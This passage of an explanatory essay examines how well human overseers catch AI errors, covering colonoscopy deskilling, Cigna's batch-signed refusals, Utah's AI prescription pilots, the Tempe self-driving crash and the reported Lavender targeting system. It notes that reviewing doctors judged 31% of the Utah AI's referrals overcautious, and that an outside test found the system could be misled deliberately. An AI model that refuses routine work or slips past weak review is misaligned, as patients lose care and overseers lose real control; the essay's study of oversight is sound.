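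In late 2021, the centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen. After that, the date of an examination determined whether the software was on. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction, while the doctors got used to the software. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

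The adenoma detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for differences between patients, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times as high as before. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors came to rely on the software and were less motivated and focused when it was off.

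The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the drop. For example, the number of patients rose after Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 examinations in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. The additional patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have looked less carefully. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a critique for the American College of Gastroenterology, Zhou (2025) notes that the study did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect how much they find.

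Chance may also have played a part. The two centres with the highest initial rates had the largest drops, which would happen if luck had raised those rates in the first period. The same pattern appears among the doctors. The rate for the five women fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. The men's drop was small enough to be due to chance.

The examinations with AI could support either side. In the second period, doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a higher rate than without it in the same months but a lower one than before it arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that earlier trials exaggerated the benefit of AI because exposure to it had made the doctors worse in the comparison examinations. But if the later patients had fewer adenomas, both rates would also have been lower than before.

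A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill among doctors who had used AI in colonoscopies. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026), Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

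| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's detection rate after the AI was withdrawn differed significantly from its rate before the AI was introduced. The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with AI, but once the researchers adjusted for which doctor performed each examination, almost none of that gain remained when the doctors went back to working without it.

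The two studies conflict less than they seem to. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after a period of using AI were 0.93 times as high as before it, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish interval ran from 0.53 to 0.89, so a modest loss is compatible with both, although the studies measured different things. The Polish doctors were also still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may disappear after the AI is gone. That would help doctors who stop using it, but most overseers keep using their system, as the Polish doctors did.

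### How many errors escape

These causes all reduce the share of errors that an overseer detects among the decisions they review. To see how many errors then escape, suppose a system makes *N* decisions a day and a share *p* of them are wrong. If an overseer reviews a random share *r* of the decisions, detects a share *d* of the errors in them and reverses every detected error in time, the number that escape is

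*N* × *p* × (1 − *r* × *d*)

If a system makes 1,000 decisions a day and 2% are wrong, it makes 20 errors. An overseer who reviews 80 decisions at random will have 1.6 errors in the sample on average. If the overseer detects 40% of the errors in the decisions reviewed, they catch 0.64 a day and miss about 19.4. If the overseer can pick out doubtful cases, so that the 80 decisions contain half of the errors, they catch 4 and miss 16.

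The table adds three invented cases in which the system or the review is different. All five assume 1,000 decisions a day.

| Case | Errors made | Errors among reviewed decisions | Detection rate | Errors caught | Errors that escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random review of 80 | 20 | 1.6 | 40% | 0.64 | 19.36 |
| Selected review of 80 | 20 | 10 | 40% | 4 | 16 |
| More reliable system, random review of 80 | 2 | 0.16 | 20% | 0.03 | 1.97 |
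| Careful review of all 1,000 | 20 | 20 | 90% | 18 | 2 |
| More reliable system, less careful review of all 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 60% | 6 | 4 |

In the third case, the system makes a tenth as many errors, and the overseer's detection rate halves because errors are so rare. The overseer catches only 1.6% of all errors, down from 3.2%, but the number that escape still falls by about 90%. The World Economic Forum essay's claim that "Capability and oversight risk rise together" is true of the share of errors that escape, but not of the harm done here, which falls almost as much as the system's error rate.

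The last two cases show that this doesn't always hold. A careful team that reviews everything catches most of the errors. If the system then halves its error rate and the team relaxes, the number of errors that get through doubles from 2 to 4. A better system can therefore lead to worse results, but only where human reviewers were already catching a large share of the errors.

An organisation needs to know both how many errors escape and what share its overseers catch. The number of escaped errors indicates how much harm to expect on an ordinary day, and if it falls far enough, using the more reliable system may be right even with weak oversight. The share caught indicates how much protection overseers would provide if the system started making more errors. Suppose a faulty update raises the more reliable system's error rate from 0.2% to 10%, or 100 errors a day. An overseer who reviews 80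 random decisions and still detects 20% of the errors in them would catch 1.6 on the first day. The low error rate of previous months would not have shown how weak the oversight was.

### What training can change

Practice is probably the best remedy for lost skills. Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in each shift, or use a simulator where that is impractical. But no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies instead of specific responses.

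Training does less to reduce misses of rare targets. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to reduce them, including making people search more slowly and having them work in pairs. Only short periods of frequent targets with feedback helped, and these also increased false alarms, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. More recent experiments have had some success with motivation and false feedback.

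Attention and trust are harder to train. Bainbridge concluded from the vigilance research that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. In a recent trial that Sánchez describes, 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy, yet those who received AI suggestions with deliberate errors reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered ones. The trial did not include untrained physicians, who might have done even worse, so training may reduce the bias without eliminating it.

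Training can raise the detection rate *d*, but it cannot remove the limits set by volume. An overseer who detected every error in 80 random decisions would still catch, on average, only 1.6 of the 20 errors. If the system grows to 10,000 decisions a day with the same error rate, it makes 200 errors, and the same overseer still catches 1.6. Reviewing 80 decisions at five minutes each already takes almost seven hours, so reviewing more means hiring people or spending less time on each decision.

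Speed also limits human monitoring, because people need time to understand a situation before they act. Bainbridge concluded that only a reliable automatic response could handle failures that develop within a few seconds. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process.

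## Where else do machines decide, and what do the people there still do?

Programmers can usually test a coding agent's work by running it, and restore the old version if the new one fails. People who oversee AI in health insurance, medicine, driving and war often can't do either. If the pattern from software holds there too, they now leave many of the decisions to AI, approve most of what reaches them, and miss a good share of the errors.

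### Health insurance: refusals signed in batches

After an American patient has a medical test, the provider sends the bill, or claim, to the patient's insurer. Many states require a doctor who works for the insurer to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds.

Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, built a system called PXDX for such claims. It checks each one against a list of the illnesses for which Cigna accepts a given test. If the patient's illness is not on the list, the software marks the claim for refusal, and a company doctor signs the refusal in a batch with many other refusals. ProPublica examined internal records with The Capitol Forum and reported that Cigna's doctors refused over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 took ten seconds.

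This is formally an approval arrangement, since a doctor signs every refusal. But one doctor refused about 121,000 claims in two months. That would take 40 hours at 1.2 seconds per claim, compared with about 10,000 hours, or more than five years of full-time work, at five minutes per claim. Cigna's monthly scorecards listed how many cases each doctor had handled, so its managers had the figures to see that nobody could be reading the files.

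Cigna called it "incorrect" to say that the process lets doctors reject claims without examining them, and said it created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings. It also said that these reviews happen after treatment, so a refusal leaves the patient with a bill but does not withhold care.

Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team developed PXDX, defends it on grounds of cost. Reviewing and refusing a claim could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay many small claims without looking at them. PXDX therefore replaced automatic payment, rather than careful review by doctors, with automatic refusal, and patients instead of the insurer paid for mistakes. For one nerve test, Cigna expected to refuse more than 17,800 claims a year that it would previously have paid, and to save about $2.4 million. Some of those refusals may have been right, because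 patients do get unnecessary tests, and Muney argues that everyone gains when health care costs less.

The doctors' signatures don't show how often they overruled the software, so correction depends on patients who appeal. Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PXDX refusal. One patient, himself a doctor, appealed Cigna's refusal to pay for a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency. The test had confirmed the deficiency, but a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the patient's records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer reversed the refusal seven months after the test.

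### What successful appeals can and cannot show

About 80% of the refusals that Cigna's customers appealed were reversed, according to Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023). UnitedHealth, another large insurer, was sued over an algorithm called nH Predict. In *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*, Potter (2026), a former insurance executive who now criticises the industry, traces the widely repeated claim that the algorithm has a "90% error rate" to this lawsuit. The families who sued allege that about 90% of appealed refusals were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed.

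Neither figure is an error rate. Let *a* be the share of refusals that patients appeal, and *v* the share of those appeals that succeed. If every successful appeal identifies a wrong refusal and every failed one a correct refusal, the share of all refusals that were wrong lies between

*a·v* and *a·v* + (1 − *a*)

The lower limit assumes that every refusal nobody appealed was right, and the upper limit that every one was wrong.

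| Refusals | Share appealed | Share of appeals that succeed | Possible share of wrong refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigna's PXDX | 5% | 80% | 4% to 99% |
| UnitedHealth's nH Predict, as alleged | 0.2% | 90% | 0.2% to 99.98% |
| All private Medicare plans, 2023 | 12% | 80% | 10% to 98% |

The figures in the Cigna row are especially rough, because the 5% is the company's own estimate for PXDX and the 80% may include other kinds of refusal. The last row uses Potter's figures for Medicare Advantage, the private version of the American public insurance for older people. Those plans refused 3.2 million requests in 2023, so appeals reversed roughly 300,000 of them.

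Patients with a strong case are probably more likely to appeal, so the true error rates are probably well below 80% or 90%. But a patient may pay a wrongly refused bill of a few hundred dollars to avoid the trouble of an appeal. To learn its error rate, an insurer would have to fully review a random sample of refusals.

### UnitedHealth's target for its staff

nH Predict compares a patient who needs rehabilitation with about six million earlier patients and predicts how many days of care the patient will need. The lead plaintiff's family say that UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of care after the 91-year-old broke his leg and ankle. They then paid for nearly a year of care themselves, until he died.

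UnitedHealth has said that nH Predict is only a guide and does not make coverage decisions, which would make it an advising system. But Potter reports that internal documents from naviHealth, the subsidiary that built it, set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the predicted number of days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. An employee under such a target can read the whole file, disagree with the prediction and still have a strong reason to follow it, so more time per case would not help much.

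In February 2025, a federal judge dismissed some of the families' claims but let them pursue UnitedHealth for breach of contract. The company has since had to hand over internal information, and the case was still open in late September 2026. Cigna and Humana, which also used nH Predict, face similar suits. The public evidence does not yet show how much the predictions influenced refusals, but the lawsuits may establish this.

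Several states have responded by requiring a clinician to decide. Since January 2025, a California law has allowed only a physician or another qualified health professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary. An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 also requires the insurer's medical director to review such refusals personally and to use independent medical judgment. The Arizona wording addresses the Cigna problem more directly, since Cigna's doctors did sign the refusals. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that doctors who rubber-stamped the software's output would struggle to meet that state's existing standards. Enforcing any of these rules will require evidence of what the doctors did before they signed.

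### Medicine: Utah's prescription pilots

In January 2026, Utah agreed to waive some of its rules for 12 months so the company Doctronic could use AI to renew prescriptions. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that federal law did not allow this either, but the US Food and Drug Administration had signalled it did not plan to intervene.

Doctronic's system covers about 190 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It asks the patient about side effects, allergies and other drugs, then either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance. Patients and pharmacists can always ask for a doctor.

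The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) describes a three-phase pilot in which a system is supposed to move from advising on prescription renewals to deciding them. At first, a doctor must approve each renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. If the system proves safe, it will then issue renewals directly and a doctor will review them soon afterwards. In the last phase, doctors will check only a random sample.

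Utah has since authorised similar pilots with other companies. Legion renews psychiatric prescriptions, and its thresholds come from a Utah Department of Commerce fact sheet. Nolla Health issues first prescriptions for acne, as ABC News reported in October in *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026).

| Pilot | Doctor reviews before sending | Doctor reviews afterwards | Later checks | Agreement with doctors required |
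|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legion | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 | Random sample each month | Over 98%, then over 99% |
| Nolla | First 100 patients, two doctors each | Up to 500 patients, at least weekly | 10% sample each month | 95%, and no serious harm |

Seven months after it began, Doctronic's pilot was still in its first phase, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The company had permission to let the AI renew prescriptions by itself, as headlines had described, but it had not yet done so.

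### How often the Utah doctors disagreed

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the results of the first five months. The AI recommended a renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed in 91% of those. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The AI referred the remaining 28% of cases to a doctor, who considered the referral overcautious in 31% of them.

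At these rates, Doctronic would recommend 720 renewals per 1,000 requests, and the first doctor would question about 65 of them. Fierce Healthcare also reports that a second doctor reviewed the questioned cases and usually disagreed with the first. In 97% of recommended renewals, at least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate, which leaves about 22 per 1,000 requests that neither supported. If Doctronic moved to its second phase without improving, those 22 would reach the pharmacy before any doctor reviewed them.

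These doctors intervened far more often than Cigna's seem to have. They had time, because the patient's request could wait, and the pilot is meant to measure how often they disagree with the system. The 91% would fall well short of the 98% that Utah requires of Legion, but the two figures may not be comparable, since a doctor who asks for a laboratory result has not necessarily rejected the renewal.

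Agreement is also an imperfect measure of safety. Doctronic's own doctors were the reviewers, and automation bias could have raised their agreement if they saw the AI's recommendation before forming a view. They also relied on information the AI had gathered, so they could not notice a symptom it had failed to ask about. *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for its medical board, reports that the reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. That is reassuring about ordinary cases, although two doctors can miss the same problem.

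Serious harm is hard to rule out with so few patients. If *p* is the probability that a renewal causes serious harm, the probability of seeing none in *n* renewals is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible, which is approximately

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If 250 renewals pass without harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 1.2%. After 1,250 without harm, it could still be as high as 0.24%, which would mean 240 patients harmed a year at 100,000 renewals a year. The first two phases can therefore show whether the system often causes harm, but finding rarer harm would require continued checks.

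It is unclear how strong the later checks will be. The state's letter says that in the second phase doctors will review renewals soon after the system issues them, while Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will sample 10% of cases. If reviewers see only a tenth of the cases, they will on average miss at least nine in ten isolated errors, though they might still detect a general decline in quality.

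### Who oversees the Utah pilots

Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state in April 2026 to suspend Doctronic's pilot. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. The state refused, saying a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. The board could not force a suspension because its role is advisory.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lets the office end the pilot at any time and requires monthly reports on how often the doctors agree with the system, along with any complaints and known harm. The office oversees the system as a whole, like the loan clerk who receives monthly totals but can switch the software off.

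Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) criticised the state's pilot for launching with limited evidence and no plans for an independent evaluation. Utah has since started an independent evaluation and removed a drug from the pilot's list. About three months into the pilot, the state had heard of no serious safety incidents, but an outside test had found weaknesses that someone could exploit by deliberately misleading the system. The state also had no robust evidence yet that patients benefited.

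By October 2026, Utah had four such pilots, and two large health systems had signed on (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*). Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, has warned of "scope creep", in which a company changes a tool after a state has accepted it, without facing the same scrutiny again. Utah took nine months to go from letting AI renew existing prescriptions to letting it issue first ones, though the two steps involved different companies and separate agreements.

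### Driving: the safety driver in Tempe

In a self-driving car, the system decides when to steer and brake, and nobody can approve each movement in advance. Companies that test these cars on public roads have often put a safety driver behind the wheel to watch and take over if necessary.

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the seconds before the crash in its 2019 report. The times below are approximate.

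| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | The sensors detected Herzberg. The software then classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and never predicted her path correctly |
| 1.2 seconds | The software recognised that a collision was imminent, but Uber had programmed a one-second delay before braking to avoid reacting to false alarms |
| 1 second | The safety driver, who had been looking down, looked back at the road |
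| 0.2 seconds | The car sounded an alert and began to slow down |

The alert gave the driver a fifth of a second, less time than people need to react, but a driver watching the road would have had longer. The NTSB found that an attentive driver could probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force. It named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip.

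The NTSB also criticised Uber, which had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving and had recently cut the crew from two people to one. Uber also had no adequate way to counter automation complacency, although recordings from inside the cars would have shown whether its drivers were watching. It had given one person a task that the vigilance research suggests few people can do for long, and it did little to check whether she was doing it.

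Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. They charged the driver with negligent homicide the next year, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish calls the human who takes the blame for a system's failure a "moral crumple zone". This is usually the person nearest to the accident, because that person's last action or omission is easy to see. The decisions that set up the failure were made earlier and involved many people.

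Elish's 2019 paper *Moral Crumple Zones* includes the case of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a control room light suggested that it had closed. The light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators acted on what the instruments seemed to show, and early accounts blamed their errors for the accident.

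Tempe fits this description only in part. The safety driver could have watched the road and braked, so she had more control than the term suggests. But the penalties did not match the NTSB's account of the causes, in which Uber's choices made both the software's failure and the driver's inattention more likely. The driver can deserve some blame and still take some of the blame that belongs to Uber.

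The same could happen to Cigna's doctors, whose names appear on refusals that software selected. One way to tell how exposed they are is to compare their power to change the outcome with the penalty they would face if it were wrong.

### Driverless taxis and remote staff

Waymo, the largest American operator of driverless taxis, carries passengers in several cities with nobody behind the wheel. If a car cannot resolve a situation, such as a confusing road closure, it can send a question to a remote worker, who sees the camera images and might indicate which lane is open. The car's software still does the driving and can reject the suggestion.

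The remote workers respond to requests about specific problems, whereas the safety driver has to watch for rare failures over long stretches of uneventful driving. The remote workers do not need to react in a fraction of a second, because the car can usually wait or pull over until someone answers. The software has to handle emergencies by itself, in line with Bainbridge's view of fast failures.

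This arrangement fails when the car does not recognise that it needs help, because it sends no request and the remote worker cannot correct its mistake. Uber's software in Tempe did not recognise the person in front of the car until it was too late.

Requests for help are also a poor measure of how often people override the system, since many are only to confirm what the car had planned. In 2023, Kyle Vogt, then the head of Waymo's competitor Cruise, said that its cars were receiving remote help 2% to 4% of the time. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that it had about 70 remote assistance workers on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or roughly one worker for every 43 cars.

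Such a ratio works only if the cars do not all need help at once. Suppose each of 3,000 cars sends one request an hour and each request takes 30 seconds. That is 25 hours of work every hour, which 70 people can easily handle. At four requests an hour, the work would occupy 100 people, and a queue would grow. Something like this happened in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut switched off traffic lights across the city. Waymo reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 intersections with dark signals, but that a spike in requests for confirmation caused a backlog, and some of the waiting cars added to the congestion.

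### War: twenty seconds for a target

In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers described Lavender, an AI system that rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. They said that at its peak, early in the war, it had marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants.

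An officer still had to approve a target before an attack, so formally Lavender only recommended targets. But the sources said officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. One said he "had zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

The sources also said that the military manually checked a sample of several hundred targets before approving widespread use, and found that the system was right about 90% of the time. If that rate applied to all 37,000 people, the system would have marked about 3,700 wrongly. Checking whether a target is a man could catch cases where the system had picked a woman, but not cases where a man had no connection to an armed group or had once owned a phone that now belonged to someone else. As with the timetable program in the silent-defect experiment, people can do a check every time and still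 miss the kind of error that matters most.

The Israeli military rejected this account, saying it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described the system as a database that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence, and said analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful under international law and the military's own rules.

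The two sides disagree about facts such as how long officers spent on each target, what they looked at and how many recommendations they rejected. Records could settle these questions, but the military has not published any. The sources had direct knowledge, and six of them gave similar accounts, but they were anonymous and may not have seen how other units worked. But a rule that analysts must verify every target does not show that they did so under wartime pressure. The report of 20-second approvals is therefore serious evidence, but it is not a measurement like Cigna's logs.

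### What the Pentagon requires

US policy on autonomous weapons does not require a human in the loop. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon revised in 2023, covers weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. These weapons must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and many also need approval from senior officials before development and again before use.

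The directive does not specify what level of human judgment is appropriate. An officer might exercise judgment by approving each target, or by activating a weapon that then picks its own targets within a certain area for an hour. This flexibility is practical because a ship's defences against incoming missiles may have to act faster than a person could approve each shot. But it also means a weapon can comply with the directive even if nobody considers the individual people it attacks.

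### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In 2026, this question led to a conflict between the Pentagon, which the government now calls the Department of War, and Anthropic, whose models the military was using. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work, but its contracts still prohibited the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives this chronology, based on the later court opinion:

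| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | Secretary of War Pete Hegseth directs the department to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts |
| 24 February | Hegseth demands that Anthropic accept such a term by 27 February |
| 26 February | Anthropic refuses |
| 3 March | Hegseth determines that the use of Claude in the department's systems is a significant supply chain risk |
| 6 March | The department orders the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days |
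| 25 September | A federal appeals court in Washington upholds the exclusion by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case |

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that current AI models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon said that it did not want weapons that operate without human involvement, but that a supplier should not dictate how the military could lawfully use its product. The two sides disagree less about the weapons than about who should set the limits. The Pentagon's case has some force, since elected governments, not companies, are normally responsible for how a country fights. Anthropic's case is that a supplier may decline to sell a product for a use in which it expects the product to fail, even if that use is lawful.

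The appeals court's majority held that the department had "ample support" for concluding that keeping Claude in its systems was a national security risk under a 2018 law on government purchasing. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the judges accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models created such a risk. The court did not decide how much human judgment a weapon needs. In August, a federal court in California had found a parallel designation under a different law to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

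According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. CCIA, an industry association, shares part of this concern. Its *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argues that the decision widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain about where they stand. The ruling still stood in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, published on 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

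The dispute matters for human oversight mainly because it could weaken the limits that suppliers set. A contract can require a human in the loop where the law does not. If the government can exclude a company that insists on such a term, other suppliers have a reason not to ask for one.

### How the fields compare

The table below compares the conditions for the human overseer in these fields with those in software. The entry for targeting relies on the officers' account, which the Israeli military disputes.

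| Field | Time for a decision | Volume | Can people undo a mistake? | How easily can the overseer check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Seconds to hours, largely up to the team | Up to hundreds of actions per instruction | Usually | Often easy, by running tests, but these miss silent defects |
| Insurance refusals | 1.2 seconds on average at Cigna | 300,000 in two months | The insurer can pay later, but lost care is hard to make up for | Possible with the patient's file, which takes minutes |
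| Prescription renewals | No fixed limit while a doctor must approve | Small so far | A doctor can stop the drug, but not undo harm already done | Possible with the right patient information |
| Driverless taxis | Fractions of a second in an emergency, longer for remote questions | Continuous, across thousands of cars | Not after a crash | Easy to see a crash, hard to foresee one |
| Targeting in Gaza | About 20 seconds, as reported | Up to 37,000 people marked | No | Hard, because the truth about a person may stay unknown |

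Of these cases, only driving forces a decision within a second, so speed alone does not explain why the human role became so small. Cigna's patients had already received their tests, so its doctors could have taken days over each claim. The 1.2 seconds reflect what the company was willing to pay for review. The officers in Gaza described pressure to produce more targets, which comes from commanders, not the technology. Both organisations could have allowed more time for each decision by making fewer of them or hiring more reviewers.

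People also did not keep the most control where mistakes are hardest to undo. Utah gives a doctor unlimited time to approve a renewal of blood pressure tablets, while the officers described taking 20 seconds over a decision to kill. Who suffers from an error, and whether that person can make the organisation notice, may better predict how much control people keep. Programmers have to repair their own faulty code, and a taxi company whose car hits someone faces an investigation and the loss of permits. Patients can appeal a refused claim, but few do. A person whom an army has wrongly marked as a militant does not know about the decision and cannot contest it.

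The evidence for the move from advising to deciding is also uneven. It is strongest for driverless taxis, which anyone can watch operating without a driver, and for software, where companies log what agents do. Cigna's records are good evidence that software in effect settled hundreds of thousands of refusals, although a doctor signed each one. Utah has documented a plan for AI to decide renewals, but doctors still approved every one in the first seven months of the Doctronic pilot. The claim that nH Predict decided when care would end rests on allegations not yet tested at trial, and the account of Lavender rests on anonymous testimony. The Pentagon dispute concerns what future contracts may allow, so it is not evidence that any military has let Claude select and attack targets by itself.

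## Does keeping a human in the decision make it better?

Cigna's doctors spent about a second on each claim, so their review is unlikely to have improved the decisions much. A more careful insurer could give its reviewers time, information and authority, but its decisions might still get worse, because a reviewer who can correct the system's errors can also overturn decisions that were right.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments that measured how well people did a task alone, how well an AI did it alone, and how well they did it together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

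People working with an AI outperformed people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations. A hospital that gives its doctors an AI will therefore probably make better decisions. But if the AI is more accurate than the doctors, the hospital might do better still by letting it decide alone.

### Why it matters who is stronger

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two experiments in which the AI was equally accurate.

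| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying photographs of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

People were good at identifying birds, and combining their judgment with the AI's worked better than either alone. On the hotel reviews, people did little better than guessing, and the combination scored four percentage points lower than the AI alone. Across all the experiments, the combination did 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone when people were stronger than the AI, and 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. This is probably because people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI.

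Combinations of humans and AI showed performance losses when the task was to make a decision, and did significantly better when it was to create something, such as a text or an image. Only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks, so the size of that benefit is uncertain. Someone writing with an AI can keep the good sentences and drop the rest, whereas oversight mostly means accepting or rejecting a whole proposal, as a loan clerk does.

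Some algebra shows why a strong system is hard to improve. Suppose the system is right in a share *a* of cases. The reviewer corrects a share *c* of its errors and spoils a share *s* of its right answers. The final accuracy is

*a*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

which is higher than *a* only if

*c*/*s* > *a*/(1 − *a*)

If the system is right 73% of the time, a reviewer improves accuracy only if the share of its errors they correct is more than 2.7 times the share of its right answers they spoil. That ratio must exceed 9 when the system is right 90% of the time, and 49 at 98%. A reviewer whose skill and habits stay the same can therefore improve the decisions of this year's system but worsen those of a more accurate one next year. A reviewer can still achieve a high ratio by intervening only on very strong evidence. For example, a clerk who stops a refusal because the file belongs to a different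 applicant will hardly ever be wrong.

The experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, so most tested much weaker AI than people use now. Stronger AI should make losses more common, unless people have also learned to defer more often. In most of the experiments, a person saw the AI's answer and then made the final decision, so the results provide little evidence about other arrangements, such as giving each party the part of the work it does best.

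### An AI that outscored physicians

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which one language model plays a panel of five doctors, one of whom looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Generalist physicians who could use reference materials correctly diagnosed 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

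An earlier version of the study, Nori, Daswani and colleagues' *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), describes the simulation. The physician or AI starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests until ready to give a diagnosis. A language model with access to the full case file provides only the information requested. If the file lacks a test result, the model makes up a plausible one. Another model grades the diagnosis against the published answer.

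These scores come from physicians and the AI working separately, so they don't measure how many of the AI's errors a reviewing physician would correct, or how many of its right answers the physician would change to wrong ones. The table below gives some possible outcomes for 100 of the hard cases, if physicians are as likely to know the answer when the AI is wrong as when it is right.

| What the reviewing physician does | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Right in the end |
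|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 83 |
| Overrules rarely, correcting 20% of errors and spoiling 1% of right answers | 3.4 | 0.8 | 85.6 |
| Overrules often, correcting 36% of errors and spoiling 20% of right answers | 6.1 | 16.6 | 72.5 |
| Always substitutes their own diagnosis | 6.1 | 53.1 | 36 |
| Always knows which of the two is right | 6.1 | 0 | 89.1 |

Even a physician who always knew which diagnosis to believe would add only about six correct diagnoses, while a confident one could easily remove ten. The study is strong evidence against letting a generalist overrule the AI on a hunch in cases like these.

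This result is weaker evidence about review in general, because checking a diagnosis can be easier than thinking of it. A physician who would never have suspected a rare infection can still order the test that confirms it or rules it out. The physicians' score also depends on their working conditions. In the 2025 version, they scored 20% without the reference materials or specialists they could have consulted in a hospital.

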